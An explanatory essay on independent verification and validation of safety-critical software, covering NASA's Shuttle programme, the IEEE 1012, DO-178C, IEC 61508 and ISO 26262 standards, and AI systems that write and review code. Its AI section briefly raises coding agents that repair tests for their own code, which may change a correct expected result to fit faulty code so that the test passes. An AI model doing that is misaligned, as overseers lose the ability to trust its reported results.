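# Independence in Verification: Separate Checkers, Information Barriers and AI-Written Code

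## Why should someone other than the developer check software?

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is the checking of software by an organisation separate from the one that develops it. The practice grew up in United States missile and space programmes from the 1960s, and customers still buy it mainly for systems in which a fault could kill people or lose a mission. The reason for it is that developers are poor judges of their own work, which covers several different concerns. Hiring a separate checker resolves fewer of them than one might expect. This has become more urgent because AI systems now write a large share of the code at some big companies and have begun to review it as well.

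### Verification, validation and the oracle

Verification means checking that a product conforms to its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validation means checking that the product does what its users need. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* describes their joint goal as finding out whether the developers built the right system and built it correctly.

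A small invented program shows how the answers can differ. A clinic keeps vaccines in a refrigerator that must never go above 8 °C, and the nurse wants a warning if it does. Somebody writes the specification as "raise the alarm if the average of the day's hourly readings is above 8 °C", and the developer writes this:

```python
def alarm(readings):
    return sum(readings) / len(readings) > 8
```

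One night the refrigerator breaks down after twenty hours at 4 °C and reads 20 °C for the next four. The average over the 24 hours is about 6.7 °C, so the function returns False. The program passes verification because the specification does not call for an alarm at that average, but it fails validation because the vaccines spent four hours at 20 °C and the nurse heard no alarm. More testing against the same specification would not help, because the fault is in the specification.

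Every test needs a way to decide whether the output is right, which testers call an oracle. The oracle may be an expected value that the tester worked out beforehand, a second program that does the same job, a mathematical proof or a person. For the vaccine alarm, a tester who works out the expected answer from the specification gets False, and the program also returns False. The nurse is also an oracle, and she would answer True. A checker who uses the author's oracle will miss any errors in it.

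Engineers often combine the two checks under the name "V&V", as the National Research Council observed in *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). The council added that, strictly speaking, everyone who writes a requirement, codes a module or runs a test is doing some V&V, including developers. It reserved the term IV&V for work by organisations "in some way independent of the developers". That definition allows for many degrees of independence, which engineers usually measure on three scales: technical, managerial and financial.

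### Where the practice came from

Wallace and Fujii (1989), in *Software Verification and Validation*, trace the method to the loss of a Mariner spacecraft on an Atlas rocket, which they date to 1961 and blame on a misused hyphen in the guidance software. Both details are wrong, though writers have often repeated the hyphen story. According to NASA's account, Mariner 1 lifted off for Venus on 22 July 1962 and veered off course, and the range safety officer sent the destruct command a little under five minutes after liftoff. Engineers traced the failure to a guidance antenna on the Atlas and to a missing bar over the letter R in an equation, which kept the program from responding as planned.

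According to Wallace and Fujii, the Air Force responded by requiring independent review of both the guidance equations and the software that implemented them for every later mission-critical space launch. Reviewing both was sensible, because a checker who only compared the code with an equation already missing its bar would have found that the two matched.

From there the method spread through the military services and on to civil aviation, nuclear power and medical devices. The earliest standard that Wallace and Fujii list is a 1970 Air Force regulation on nuclear weapon software. NASA brought IV&V to the Space Shuttle's flight software in 1988, two years after the Challenger accident. It set up a permanent IV&V Program in 1993, which it describes as a direct result of recommendations from the National Research Council and the presidential commission on the accident.

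### Three problems that independence is meant to solve

NASA argues in *IV&V Surveillance* that a developer can cope with a system's size by adding people, but cannot become objective about its own work that way. Even a separate test team inside the developer's organisation regards the product as partly its own, and people find it uncomfortable to consider that they might be wrong. This description is fair, but it combines three problems that need different remedies. A checker may share the author's mistake, may see the mistake but have a reason to pass the work anyway, or may lack the power or time to act on a mistake they have found or are about to find.

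The vaccine alarm can illustrate all three. Suppose the clinic has corrected the specification, so the alarm now goes off whenever any single reading is above 8 °C, but the program has another flaw. During a power cut the sensor sends no readings, and the program stores the missing readings as 0 °C, so no alarm sounds as the refrigerator warms up.

**The shared mistake.** The clinic hires an outside testing firm that has its own budget, reports to the clinic's director, can take as long as it likes and may block the release. The firm's tester does think of missing readings. But she learned to program in much the same way as the developer did. Filling a gap with a zero seems natural to her, so she writes down "no alarm" as the expected result. The program produces that result and passes. She had nothing to gain from passing it, and nobody pressured her to. The clinic needed someone who understood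 the problem differently, such as a refrigeration technician, who would have asked at once what happens in a power cut.

The National Research Council calls this quality a "fresh viewpoint". It says the checking team must form its own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers, which lets the team find subtle errors that the developers' own tests and reviews have missed. Working for a separate employer does not guarantee a fresh viewpoint, as the invented tester shows.

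**Conflict of interest.** Now suppose that the developer's company has a refrigeration technician on its test team. He spots the flaw on his first afternoon, but his bonus depends on delivery by the end of the month, and the people who wrote the program sit at the next desk. He notes the power cut as "rare, fix later" and signs. This is a conflict of interest, a situation in which a checker's other interests or duties could distort his judgement. His fresh viewpoint helped him find the flaw, but neither that nor another month of testing would have removed his reasons to approve the program.

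A conflict of interest doesn't require dishonesty either. Writing about checkers who work for the developing company, the council mentioned corporate profit and expediency, but also peer pressure, which can delay the reporting of results. It saw a risk that checkers who work side by side with the developers under the same managers will unknowingly approve faulty group decisions. The first two problems begin to overlap here, since a person who wants to agree with colleagues may come to see things as they do. They still need different remedies, because changing who pays a checker doesn't supply knowledge the checker lacks.

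**The checker without power or time.** Finally, suppose that the clinic's insurer sends a technician whose pay does not depend on the result. She reports the flaw, but the project manager, who alone decides what happens to such reports, files hers without acting on it and ships the program. Or the manager cuts her visit from two weeks to two days, and she runs out of time before testing a power cut. Either way, the clinic gets the same faulty alarm, even though she did not share the mistake and had no wish to hide it.

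The council considered this a practical danger. It wrote that the amount of checking should depend on what the product needs, but often depends on the funds available and the cost of missing a launch date. Tight deadlines and budgets, it added, can push managers to reduce IV&V exactly when they should extend it. Zelkowitz and Rus report in *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation* that the Shuttle programme's IV&V contractor covered 15 software functions in 1988 but only six of those from 1992. They attribute this to budget and resource limits, which led the contractor to concentrate on the most critical phases of flight, such as ascent and descent.

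The cut does not necessarily mean the checking was inadequate, since no checker can examine everything. NASA says development teams are orders of magnitude larger than their IV&V teams, and its standard requires checkers to focus their effort where the risk is greatest. Checking six well-chosen functions might be a better use of the money than covering fifteen thinly. Whether a narrower scope is sensible depends on whether the checkers chose it based on risk or someone else chose it for them to limit costs. Both apparently played a part in the Shuttle's case.

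The shared mistake and the conflict of interest would look the same to the clinic, because in each case it would hold a signed statement that a competent tester examined the program and passed it. A customer who is told only that software was "independently checked" therefore can't tell which of the three problems the arrangement dealt with, and has to ask about each of them.

An information barrier (also called a Chinese Wall or ethical wall) is a set of rules and controls that keeps one group's information from another. Banks and law firms use these barriers to guard against conflicts of interest, and David Brewer and Michael Nash turned the practice into a formal policy for computer systems. A software team can use the same kind of barrier to keep the developer's reasoning from the checker.

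### When an AI system is the author

AI systems that write code are built on large language models. A large language model is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training on text and code, that a computer uses to work out a likely continuation of the text it receives. That text, called the context, includes the instructions, the conversation so far, any supplied files and the results of any tools. The model answers using only this context and what it learned in training.

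A coding agent is a model with tools that let it read, write and run code. The model produces a request, such as to open a file or run the tests. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context. The model then produces another request, and this repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops the agent.

A mistake can pass from author to checker. If an agent decides to store missing readings as zero and then writes the tests in the same session, its earlier decision is still in the context when it works out the expected results, so the tests may expect zero too. Starting a new session clears the context, but any tendency towards zero that came from training remains because the model is the same.

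The companies that build these models publish self-reported figures on how much of their own code the models write. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Infobae, in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), noted that the company did not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or make clear how much of the generated code is used without human editing. Anthropic warned investors that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics. It also sells Claude as a programming tool, so the figure also serves as advertising.

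In June, *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's production code. That figure counted lines merged into the codebase, while the September figure counts "contributions", so the two give only a rough sense of the trend.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares this with a survey by Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools. The 1,149 professionals surveyed estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Nobody has measured the share across the industry. By October Pichai was calling his own number "meaningless" because, he said, AI now influences every piece of code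 that Google's engineers touch, as *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* (Hindustan Times) reported. He also said that rollbacks, in which developers restore an earlier version after a fault, had fallen by a third. This is some evidence that quality has not collapsed, but it also comes from Google, and developers only roll back code after somebody has noticed a fault.

For checking, the share of code may matter less than the volume. Business Standard, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from Anthropic's filing that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to the end of September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. An engineer who spent one hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need more than 45 hours a day to keep up at the same pace. Engineers must therefore be reading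 faster, reading a smaller share of the code or handing the reading to something else. Anthropic reports that it uses Claude both to write code and to review it.

Agents are starting to take over the oracle as well. Katelyn Lesse, who leads Anthropic's platform engineering team, said in October 2026 that Claude writes all of her team's code, according to an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码，工程师转向系统设计与验证*). Her engineers remain responsible for design and verification. When the team moved a large codebase from one programming language to another, people designed the method for confirming that the result was as expected, and agents did much of the detailed checking. The company also lets agents repair tests without human intervention. A test contains its own expected result, so an agent that repairs one may be correcting a bad oracle or changing a good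 one to fit faulty code, and the test passes in both cases.

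## What makes a verifier technically, managerially and financially independent?

A coding agent that repairs the tests for its own code has almost no independence, while a separate organisation with its own engineers, managers and budget has about as much as a customer can buy. Most checkers fall in between. Engineers describe how independent a checker is by asking whether it makes its own technical judgements, who directs it and who controls its money.

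The National Research Council called independence the most misunderstood characteristic of independent verification and validation (IV&V), and in its 1993 Shuttle report it defined technical, managerial and financial independence. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) uses the same three kinds in Annex C of Standard 1012, on software verification and validation. IEEE (2005) labelled the annex "informative" in the 2004 edition, which means that it explains terms and is not binding. The two texts share whole phrases, so their agreement should not count as that of two separate authorities. Their most important difference is whether the checker must be independent only of the people who write the software or also of the managers who ordered it.

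### Technical independence

A verifier is technically independent when it forms its own understanding of the problem, with its own people and, where practical, its own tools. The council insists that the team do this without influence from the developers "in all instances". IEEE is slightly milder, saying that the checkers "should" work out for themselves what the problem is and how the proposed system solves it. Both exclude anyone who took part in the development. The council also wants people who know the system, or who have enough related experience to learn it quickly.

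In practice, the order in which the verifier works matters a great deal. A technically independent tester of the vaccine alarm would talk to the nurse, list the situations the alarm has to handle and write down the correct response to each before opening the developer's tests. If she starts from the developer's test cases, she may check every one carefully and never notice that none covers a power cut.

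This kind of independence addresses shared mistakes by giving a second person the chance to reach a different answer, but that person may still reach the same wrong one. The outside tester who expected "no alarm" had formed her own view, and she still filled the gap with a zero.

The loss of technical independence is hard to see from outside, since a verifier who has absorbed the developers' assumptions still produces test reports that look much like anyone else's. One sign is that everyone misses the same things, because people who work from the same checklist will skip the same questions, however many of them there are. On the Shuttle, the council found that the development companies' own inspectors paid little attention to abnormal situations such as hardware failures or crew errors. The inspectors considered these situations explicitly only when they asked how a program loop ends or how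 code behaves over repeated passes. Herbert Hecht, who studied Shuttle software errors for NASA, had found that rare conditions were the leading cause of the problems that turned up late in testing.

### When the verifier has to share a tool

The verifier should also use or build its own testing and analysis tools. Intermetrics, the outside company that checked most of the Shuttle's flight software, had tools for tracing how data in one part of the code depended on other parts, comparing versions of the code and finding fixed memory addresses, according to the National Research Council's interim report of July 1992.

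Some tools are too large to duplicate, such as a compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run, or a simulator that stands in for a spacecraft. The council accepts sharing where a second version is impractical, and IEEE accepts it where one would cost too much. The verifier must then test the shared tool to make sure that a fault in it is not hiding a fault in the software.

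Suppose the clinic's developer tests the vaccine alarm on a simulated refrigerator. The verifier writes her own tests, including one for a power cut, but runs them on the same simulator. During the simulated power cut, the temperature rises, the simulated sensor keeps reporting it, the alarm sounds and the test passes. In the real refrigerator, the sensor also loses power and sends nothing. The verifier chose the right case and expected result, but the simulator never reproduced the gap in readings, which the program handles badly. She would have found this by testing the simulator on its own, cutting the simulated power and comparing the output with that of a real sensor. To check a compiler, she could compile small programs whose results she has worked out by hand.

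IEEE exempts off-the-shelf tools with an extensive history of use from these tests, and considers checking their input data more important. The council's version of the rule has no such exemption. The exemption is sensible to the extent that earlier users of a popular compiler have probably already run into its worst faults, but those users found the faults that mattered in their own programs. If the developer and the verifier both depend on a feature that few other people have needed, the tool's long history is weak evidence that the feature works, and a fault in it will mislead them both. Where lives are at stake, a few tests of the features the software relies on seem worth the effort.

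On the Shuttle, the tool sharing was unusual because Intermetrics, the verifier, also supplied the compiler that the developers used. When the software moved from 16-bit to 20-bit memory addresses, programmers used some address bits that belonged to the processor, which could have sent the program to an unknown place in memory. According to the council, Intermetrics filed five reports on the problem, which was fixed by changing documents and the compiler. The company also reported errors in the programming language's library of ready-made functions. The shared-tool rule requires this kind of checking, and Intermetrics deserves credit for doing it. A customer would still have more reason to trust such tests if the tester were not also the supplier.

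### Managerial independence

A verifier has managerial independence when it answers to managers outside the development project and chooses which parts of the system to examine, which techniques to use, what schedule to follow and which technical issues to pursue. The council and IEEE agree that "outside" means outside the programme's management as well as the developer's. The council adds that the verifier's schedule has to fit within the system's own, so a verifier can't delay a launch just by planning long tests.

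Both also call for the verifier to report its findings to the developers and to management at the same time. If the developers saw a finding first, they could persuade the verifier to weaken or drop it before any manager heard of it, and if only the managers saw it, the repair would be delayed. IEEE specifies that the verifier must not need the development group's approval to submit a result.

Managerial independence mainly helps a checker who lacks power or time. The insurer's technician could put the power cut at the top of her list and decide for herself how long to spend on it. Her report would go to somebody above the project manager, so the project manager could no longer file it unseen. Managerial independence also weakens one conflict of interest, because the people whose work she judges don't decide on her promotion. Somebody in management still decides whether to fix the flaw, and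 may have good reasons not to, but has to make that decision knowingly.

Loss of managerial independence is easier to detect than loss of technical independence because it leaves traces in documents. For example, the documents may show that someone outside the checking team listed the functions to examine, or that a finding needed a developer's signature before it could go further. NASA now tries to prevent the first problem through *SWE-141*, an entry in its software engineering handbook. Under this rule, the IV&V provider assesses the risks itself and uses that assessment to decide which software behaviours to analyse and how rigorously.

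### Financial independence

A verifier has financial independence when somebody outside the development project controls its budget. The council requires this control to be outside both the contractor that builds the software and the programme that manages it, while IEEE requires only that it be outside "the development organization". If a programme office does no development itself, buys software from one company and pays another to check it, the checker meets IEEE's condition but not the council's.

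Money can distort a checker's judgement, as it did for the technician whose bonus depended on delivery by the end of the month. It can also run out. IEEE describes how managers at the company doing the development move money from checking to solving development problems when the project gets into difficulty. Financial independence therefore addresses conflicts of interest and part of the problem of power and time. It doesn't improve the checker's understanding, and it doesn't guarantee a generous budget, because an outside body can also be short of money.

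The usual signs that a verifier has lost financial independence are work that stops halfway or a team that shrinks while its task stays the same. As with the Shuttle's narrowed scope, it matters who decided on the cut and whether that person would have had to deal with the verifier's findings.

NASA now funds and manages IV&V independently of the project being checked. But when the agency's IV&V programme can't afford to cover a project that qualifies, the project is expected to fund the checking itself or obtain a waiver. A checker paid by the project is not financially independent under the council's definition, even if it is independent in other respects.

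### Five ways to organise the checking

Organisations combine the three kinds of independence in a few standard ways, of which the council described four and IEEE five. IEEE grades each kind as rigorous, conditional or minimal, which the table shows as full, partial and minimal. The council used no fixed grades, so the table paraphrases its descriptions. Where both describe a combination but a cell has only one entry, they broadly agree.

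| Form | Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation does the checking and reports to people outside the development project | Full | Full | Full |
| Modified | A "prime integrator" runs the whole project, with separate organisations to develop and to check | Council: partial; IEEE: full | Partial | Council: little; IEEE: full |
| Integrated (IEEE only) | Separately managed and funded checkers work beside the developers and comment on unfinished work | Partial | Full | Full |
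| Internal | The developing company checks its own product, with a separate team | Partial | Partial | Council: lost; IEEE: partial |
| Embedded | Checkers work alongside the developers, inside the same organisation and under its control | Minimal or none | Minimal or none | Minimal or none |

The US Navy's Trident submarine programme used the classical form, with one Navy laboratory developing the software and another checking it. The developer and the checker can therefore share an employer, as long as the customer keeps their people, managers and money apart.

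The two bodies disagree most about the modified form. The council saw that the checkers took their direction and funding from the same part of the prime integrator as the developers did. IEEE considered financial independence intact because the integrator sets aside a separate budget for checking. That is hard to reconcile with IEEE's own definition, which depends on who controls the budget. IEEE describes the prime integrator as doing some or all of the development, so by that definition it should not control the money for checking. Setting aside a budget doesn't remove that control, because a manager can usually take the money back later.

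IEEE's position on technical independence in the modified form is more convincing than the council's. The council wrote that the form lacks complete technical independence because of who directs and funds the checkers, but those arrangements don't by themselves change how a checker understands the problem. The council itself rated the Shuttle's outside checkers, whom it placed in the modified form, as having good technical independence.

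The council and IEEE also disagree about the internal form. The council says a customer should regard financial independence as lost when one company does both the development and the checking. IEEE rates financial independence in this form as conditional, although it also says that the development group controls the checkers' budget. They may have had different arrangements in mind. The council's internal team reports to a different level of management than the developers do. IEEE asks only that the company use its own staff, "preferably" people who did not work directly on the development, so its internal form could include some arrangements with very little independence.

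Checkers in the integrated form have their own managers and money, but IEEE rates their technical independence lower because they sit in on the developers' inspections and reviews, where they hear the developers' reasoning before they have finished their own. IEEE considers the quick feedback worth this loss of independence. Embedded checkers also work closely with the developers, but have none of the integrated form's protections. Their main job is to make sure that the developers follow the agreed procedures, and IEEE notes that they are not asked to assess the original solution or run independent tests.

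### The Space Shuttle in the early 1990s

The Shuttle illustrates these categories well because it had several kinds of checker at once. IBM wrote the primary flight software, about 500,000 lines of code, and Rockwell wrote a smaller backup system that could take over in an emergency. Rocketdyne wrote the software that controlled the main engines. NASA's Shuttle programme office managed all three contractors, and its Shuttle Avionics Software Control Board ruled on changes to the software.

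GAO (1991), the auditing office of the US Congress, described how IBM checked its own Shuttle software with a group that worked for the programme office under the same contract and did not report to the manager of software development. This is the internal form of independence. The team had some managerial independence, because it had its own chain of command inside IBM. From NASA's point of view it had no financial independence, because IBM earned money from both writing the software and approving it. Its technical independence was partial. It could draw on long experience, as IBM estimated that its Shuttle software staff averaged 13 years on the job, but it shared an employer, an environment and a culture with the programmers.

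Programme officials told GAO that this was independent enough, and pointed out that the Air Force also allowed a checker inside the main contractor's company if it reported to someone above the software development team. GAO disagreed. NASA's own guidebook called for a checker that was neither the developer nor the buyer of the software and had no stake in its success. IBM's team was part of the developer, so it didn't meet that standard.

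Staff at IBM and Rockwell also did a narrower check with real technical separation. Before a mission, another contractor assembled the final flight software. According to the National Research Council, other IBM and Rockwell employees then independently rebuilt it and compared the two versions bit by bit. The comparison could reveal a mistake in the assembly but not a flaw in the underlying code, which would have appeared in both versions because both groups started from that code.

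NASA hired Intermetrics in 1988 to check the primary and backup software, and Intermetrics' subcontractor, Smith Advanced Technology, checked the engine software. The council classified them under the modified form, with NASA's programme office as prime integrator. They reported to NASA at the same level as the development companies. The council judged that they had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence.

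Intermetrics lacked managerial independence because the control board decided which functions it could investigate. This was not obvious from its day-to-day work. NASA officials told GAO that they had given the company almost total autonomy in developing its approach.

A problem with numerical precision shows why the difference mattered. Shuttle programs stored many numbers in single precision, which saves memory, and others in double precision, which is more exact. Mixing the two can cause errors. After one such error was found, the board asked the developers and Intermetrics to look for others. Intermetrics built a tool that found more than 3,400 places in the primary software where the code assigned a number of one precision to a variable of the other. It lacked the time and resources to analyse the backup software in the same way. Then, before flight STS-39, the programme office saved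 money by limiting the detailed analysis to functions it considered critical to safety. The council reported that this left out the Lambert routine, which calculates engine firings for a rendezvous in orbit.

In May 1992, while the crew of the Shuttle Endeavour was trying to reach a satellite that needed repair, the Lambert routine failed to produce an answer. The routine held the Shuttle's position and velocity in double precision but the limits for the calculation in single precision. The crew nearly had to abandon the repair before somebody worked around the problem by sending up a suitable value from the ground. A senior member of IBM's technical staff said that the company had coded the software properly and that it had therefore passed all its preflight tests. He was right in the same sense that the first vaccine alarm was, since the code met its requirements.

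The council thought that Intermetrics "may well have" found the error if the programme office had let it continue. That is plausible, but there are two reasons for caution. Intermetrics told the council that it had done the precision work as a systems-engineering task, separately from its role as the IV&V contractor. The council's interim report also traces the error to a 1991 update, so the version that Intermetrics had analysed may not have contained it. Still, the episode shows that the programme office was able to stop the company's analysis because of cost.

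GAO counted 219 recommendations from Intermetrics, of which NASA had implemented six. Another 51 were waiting for analysis or review, and NASA had put off 29 as minor. It had dismissed the remaining 133 as invalid or as requiring no change to the software. This could mean that NASA ignored Intermetrics, or that Intermetrics reported a great many small things. An Intermetrics director told GAO that the company generally agreed with NASA's decisions, had not contested any of them and could have appealed to NASA headquarters. The council, however, described a contractor with no higher authority to turn to when it believed that something needed attention. Even if Intermetrics could appeal, its failure to do so proves little, because a company has an obvious reason not to appeal against the office that pays it.

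The loss of financial independence was plainer, because the programme office, which would have had to act on the checkers' findings, could also decide whether to keep the checkers. By 1992 the contract had shrunk from 40 people to 24 and cost $3.2 million a year, out of more than $100 million for all the flight software. The programme office had to choose between competing uses of its budget, and it wanted to end the contract, first in 1991 and then by October 1992, because it thought the money would do more good elsewhere. NASA kept the contract after the council objected.

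The Johnson Space Center in Houston had an office for safety, reliability and quality assurance, which reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme. The council therefore classed it as managerially independent of the programme. However, the programme office funded part of its checking work, so the safety office was not financially independent. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the standard forms, and it shows why managerial and financial independence need separate names.

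The council did not grade the office's technical independence, but other findings suggest that it was weak in practice. The office's staff had not written the software, which satisfies the rule about separate people, but they could hardly form their own understanding of it. According to the council, the one civil servant assigned to software safety could do little more than attend meetings, and the office could not compel the development companies to give it information. The office did have a vote on the control board. The interim report noted that when the office proposed to take over some of Intermetrics's work, it planned to check that the developers had followed their procedures, without evaluating the software itself.

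The council recommended moving responsibility for IV&V outside both the Shuttle programme and the centres that helped develop and operate the software. Johnson was one of those centres, so its safety office would not have qualified even with more staff and its own budget. The headquarters safety office in Washington was a possible home, and the council mentioned that the Air Force and Navy sometimes used a similar arrangement. But the council also found that this office lacked technical software expertise and had no authority to enforce standards. Intermetrics would have reported to a more independent office, but one that did not yet have much power to act on the findings.

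## How much independence do the standards require?

The Shuttle programme office decided how much independent checking to pay for, using the same budget that covered everything else. Standards take part of that decision away from the project by setting requirements in advance. Under the main safety standards, the more harm a fault could do, the more independent checking the software needs.

The principle is a compromise over cost, because outside teams are expensive and most programs can't hurt anybody. A clinic would waste its money by hiring a separate firm to check the program that prints its appointment letters, but the same fee might be well spent on the vaccine alarm. Somebody therefore assigns the software a level based on the harm it could do, and the level determines how much checking it gets and sometimes who may do it. That assignment matters because moving a program down one level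 can remove an independent checker.

### IEEE 1012's four integrity levels

IEEE Standard 1012 covers software for any purpose. Its 2004 edition sets out four "integrity levels" based on the consequences of a failure and the chance of mitigating them.

| Level | Consequences if the software fails | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Grave: loss of life, loss of the system, economic or social loss | Impossible |
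| 3 | Serious: permanent injury, major damage to the system's working, economic or social impact | Partial or complete |
| 2 | Minor | Complete |
| 1 | Negligible | Unnecessary |

If spoiled vaccine could lead to a death and nobody would notice the fault in time, the alarm belongs at level 4. Having a nurse read an ordinary thermometer twice a day might lower it to level 3. IEEE accepts this reasoning and lets the checkers suggest such precautions to lower the level.

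An annex offers a second scheme, which combines the severity of the outcome with the likelihood of the situation in which the error matters. For the alarm that stores missing readings as 0 °C, that situation is a power cut. A clinic that expects occasional power cuts and thinks a death is possible would assign level 3 or 4. If it expects infrequent power cuts and thinks the worst outcome is a severe illness, it would assign level 1. Both could be honest judgements about the same program. IEEE says the buyer, the supplier, the developer and an independent authority such as a regulator should agree on the level, so the developer shouldn't set it alone.

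The level determines the minimum set of checking tasks and how thoroughly to do them. At level 4, for example, the checkers might document a hazard analysis formally and consider the failure of each module. At level 3, they might consider only significant failures and record them informally during a design review.

The level has much less effect on who does the work. IEEE 1012 links the two in its annex on independence, which is not binding. The annex says that level 4 "generally" requires the classical form, with a fully separate organisation, but that this requirement comes from regulations and other standards imposed on the project. It calls the modified form appropriate for level 3 and recommends no form for levels 2 and 1. Following an IEEE standard is also voluntary. It seems a company could check its own level 4 software and still conform to IEEE 1012, unless a regulator or a customer's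 contract required more.

### From plans for checking to artificial intelligence

The first edition of IEEE 1012, in 1986, prescribed the contents of a verification and validation plan and listed minimum tasks only for critical software. The 1998 edition covered the checking itself. IEEE described the 2004 changes as minor, although they added security analysis to the required tasks and the integrated form to the annex on independence. The 2012 edition applied to whole systems and hardware as well as software, although the title did not name hardware until 2016. According to IEEE (2025), its standards board approved the current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, in November 2024, and IEEE published it on 22 August 2025.

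IEEE's keywords for the new edition include "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "adaptive", but neither the public abstract nor the scope statement mentions AI. The scope covers systems, software and hardware that an organisation acquires, develops, maintains or reuses. IEEE sells the full standard, which is 309 pages long. The public descriptions show that AI appears somewhere in it, but not what the standard requires or whether AI appears as something to check, a tool for checking, or both.

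An earlier IEEE proposal points towards the first of these. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on its draft framework for managing the risks of AI, IEEE recommended using the integrity levels of Standard 1012, with IV&V where the public needed that protection. The proposal concerned AI systems as products that somebody else would check, and gave no guidance on whether an AI system could be the checker.

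### Which NASA projects must have IV&V

NASA has a simpler rule than IEEE, and a binding one. Requirement SWE-141 of NPR 7150.2, the agency's rules for software engineering, makes IV&V compulsory for three groups of projects, which NASA describes as follows:

- **Category 1** includes human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime and projects that carry significant radioactive material.
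- **Category 2 with a Class A or B payload** covers projects that cost between $250 million and $1 billion, and cheaper ones with a high priority, provided that NASA has a low tolerance for risk to the payload.
- **Selected projects** are those that the head of a mission directorate, one of the divisions that run NASA's missions, chooses individually.

Harm therefore includes the loss of money and scientific results. A space telescope with no crew needs IV&V if it costs enough.

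Revisions B and C of the rules let NASA's Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance select further projects for IV&V, while revision D gives that power to the mission directorate. This moves the choice closer to the people whose work the IV&V team would check, since a directorate has missions to launch and budgets to keep to. The change may matter less than it seems, because NASA's *SWE-223* suggests that the safety chief can still direct IV&V for projects outside the usual criteria.

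The safety chief decides whether a project may avoid or reduce IV&V. The project must explain in writing why this would not endanger safety or the mission. Safety staff at the project's NASA centre review the request, and an advisory board makes a recommendation to the chief. Revision D turned the chief's final say from expected practice into a requirement. The Shuttle lacked this protection in the early 1990s, when the programme office could propose ending the IV&V contract to save its own money.

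NASA also restricts who can do the work. Its own Katherine Johnson IV&V Facility is the sole provider unless the agency approves another, and the provider can't belong to a company associated with the developer. The team should start by the project's first formal decision point, or by the review of the system's requirements if there isn't one. An early start would have helped with the first vaccine alarm because its fault was in the specification, where one sentence would have been easy to correct before anybody wrote code from it.

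### What NASA's IV&V team has to do

NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (NASA-STD-8739.8B, 2022) sets out the team's duties. The team chooses which parts of the software to examine based on risk, checks their requirements, design, code and tests, and runs analysis tools on the source code. It must confirm that the project's tests have objective pass criteria for abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

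For the most dangerous functions, the team must use independent testing, not just the developer's tests, to verify every software requirement that traces to a hazardous event, its cause or a measure against it. This NASA rule would require the checker to test a power cut only if the clinic's hazard analysis listed one.

The team must also ensure that the project deals with the defects the team reports. That is a stronger duty than Intermetrics had on the Shuttle, where NASA implemented few of the company's recommendations.

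Other provisions bring the team closer to the project. The team negotiates its plan with the project, and a safety official outside the project's management must agree to it. The project's managers and engineers may review the team's verification work and audit its methods. The team also takes part in the developers' peer reviews, which in IEEE's view reduces its technical independence somewhat, but NASA accepts this because acting on findings costs less during development.

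That is probably a good exchange for a team with its own managers and budget, but the negotiated plan is a weak point. If the plan leaves out the analysis of a backup computer, the team may have judged the risk to be low, or it may have given in to a project manager who wanted fewer interruptions. The plan must list the analyses the team will skip after considering risk and resources, so an outsider can at least see the omission and ask about it.

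### Aircraft, industrial plant and cars

Three other standards apply the same principle in different industries. DO-178C covers aircraft software. Two aviation standards bodies, RTCA in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, developed it jointly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells new applicants for aircraft type approval to use it. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure rises too high. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508's approach to road vehicles.

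DO-178C divides the work into objectives, such as showing that the code complies with the requirements, and marks some of them as needing independence. IEC 61508 specifies who may carry out the functional safety assessment, an overall judgement on whether the system is safe enough. ISO 26262 grades the independence of its "confirmation measures", which include a similar assessment, from I0 to I3. The table shows how the demands grow, with each row going up one level in all three standards. The levels in a row are not equivalent, because each industry defines its own.

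| Step | DO-178C: objectives needing independence | IEC 61508 (2010): minimum for the safety assessment | ISO 26262 (2018): grade for the safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Level D: 5 of 26 | SIL 1: independent person | ASIL A: no requirement |
| Second | Level C: 8 of 62 | SIL 2: independent person or department | ASIL B: I0 |
| Third | Level B: 21 of 69 | SIL 3: independent department or organisation | ASIL C: I2 |
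| Highest | Level A: 33 of 71 | SIL 4: independent organisation | ASIL D: I3 |

The aircraft counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software. Other published summaries give the same totals but three fewer independent objectives at every level (30, 18, 5 and 2 for levels A to D). The exact figures need checking against the standard before anyone relies on them. By either count, independence applies to fewer than half of the objectives even at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic.

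What counts as independent also varies. Under DO-178C, verification is independent if someone other than the author does it, even a colleague at the next desk. For quality assurance, which checks whether people followed the agreed process, independence also includes the authority to get problems corrected. As the possible harm rises, DO-178C requires independence for more checks, but it doesn't require the checkers to be more separate from the authors.

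IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require increasing degrees of separation between author and checker. Under IEC 61508, an independent organisation has separate management and other resources. In the middle of the range, where the standard allows a choice of assessor, a new or complex design calls for the more independent one. ISO 26262 only recommends a measure graded I0, but whoever carries it out must not be the author. I1 requires the measure to be carried out by someone other than the author. I2 requires someone from a different team with a different immediate boss, and I3 requires someone from a department or organisation that is independent in management, resources and the authority to release the product. I3 therefore covers much of what IEEE calls managerial and financial independence.

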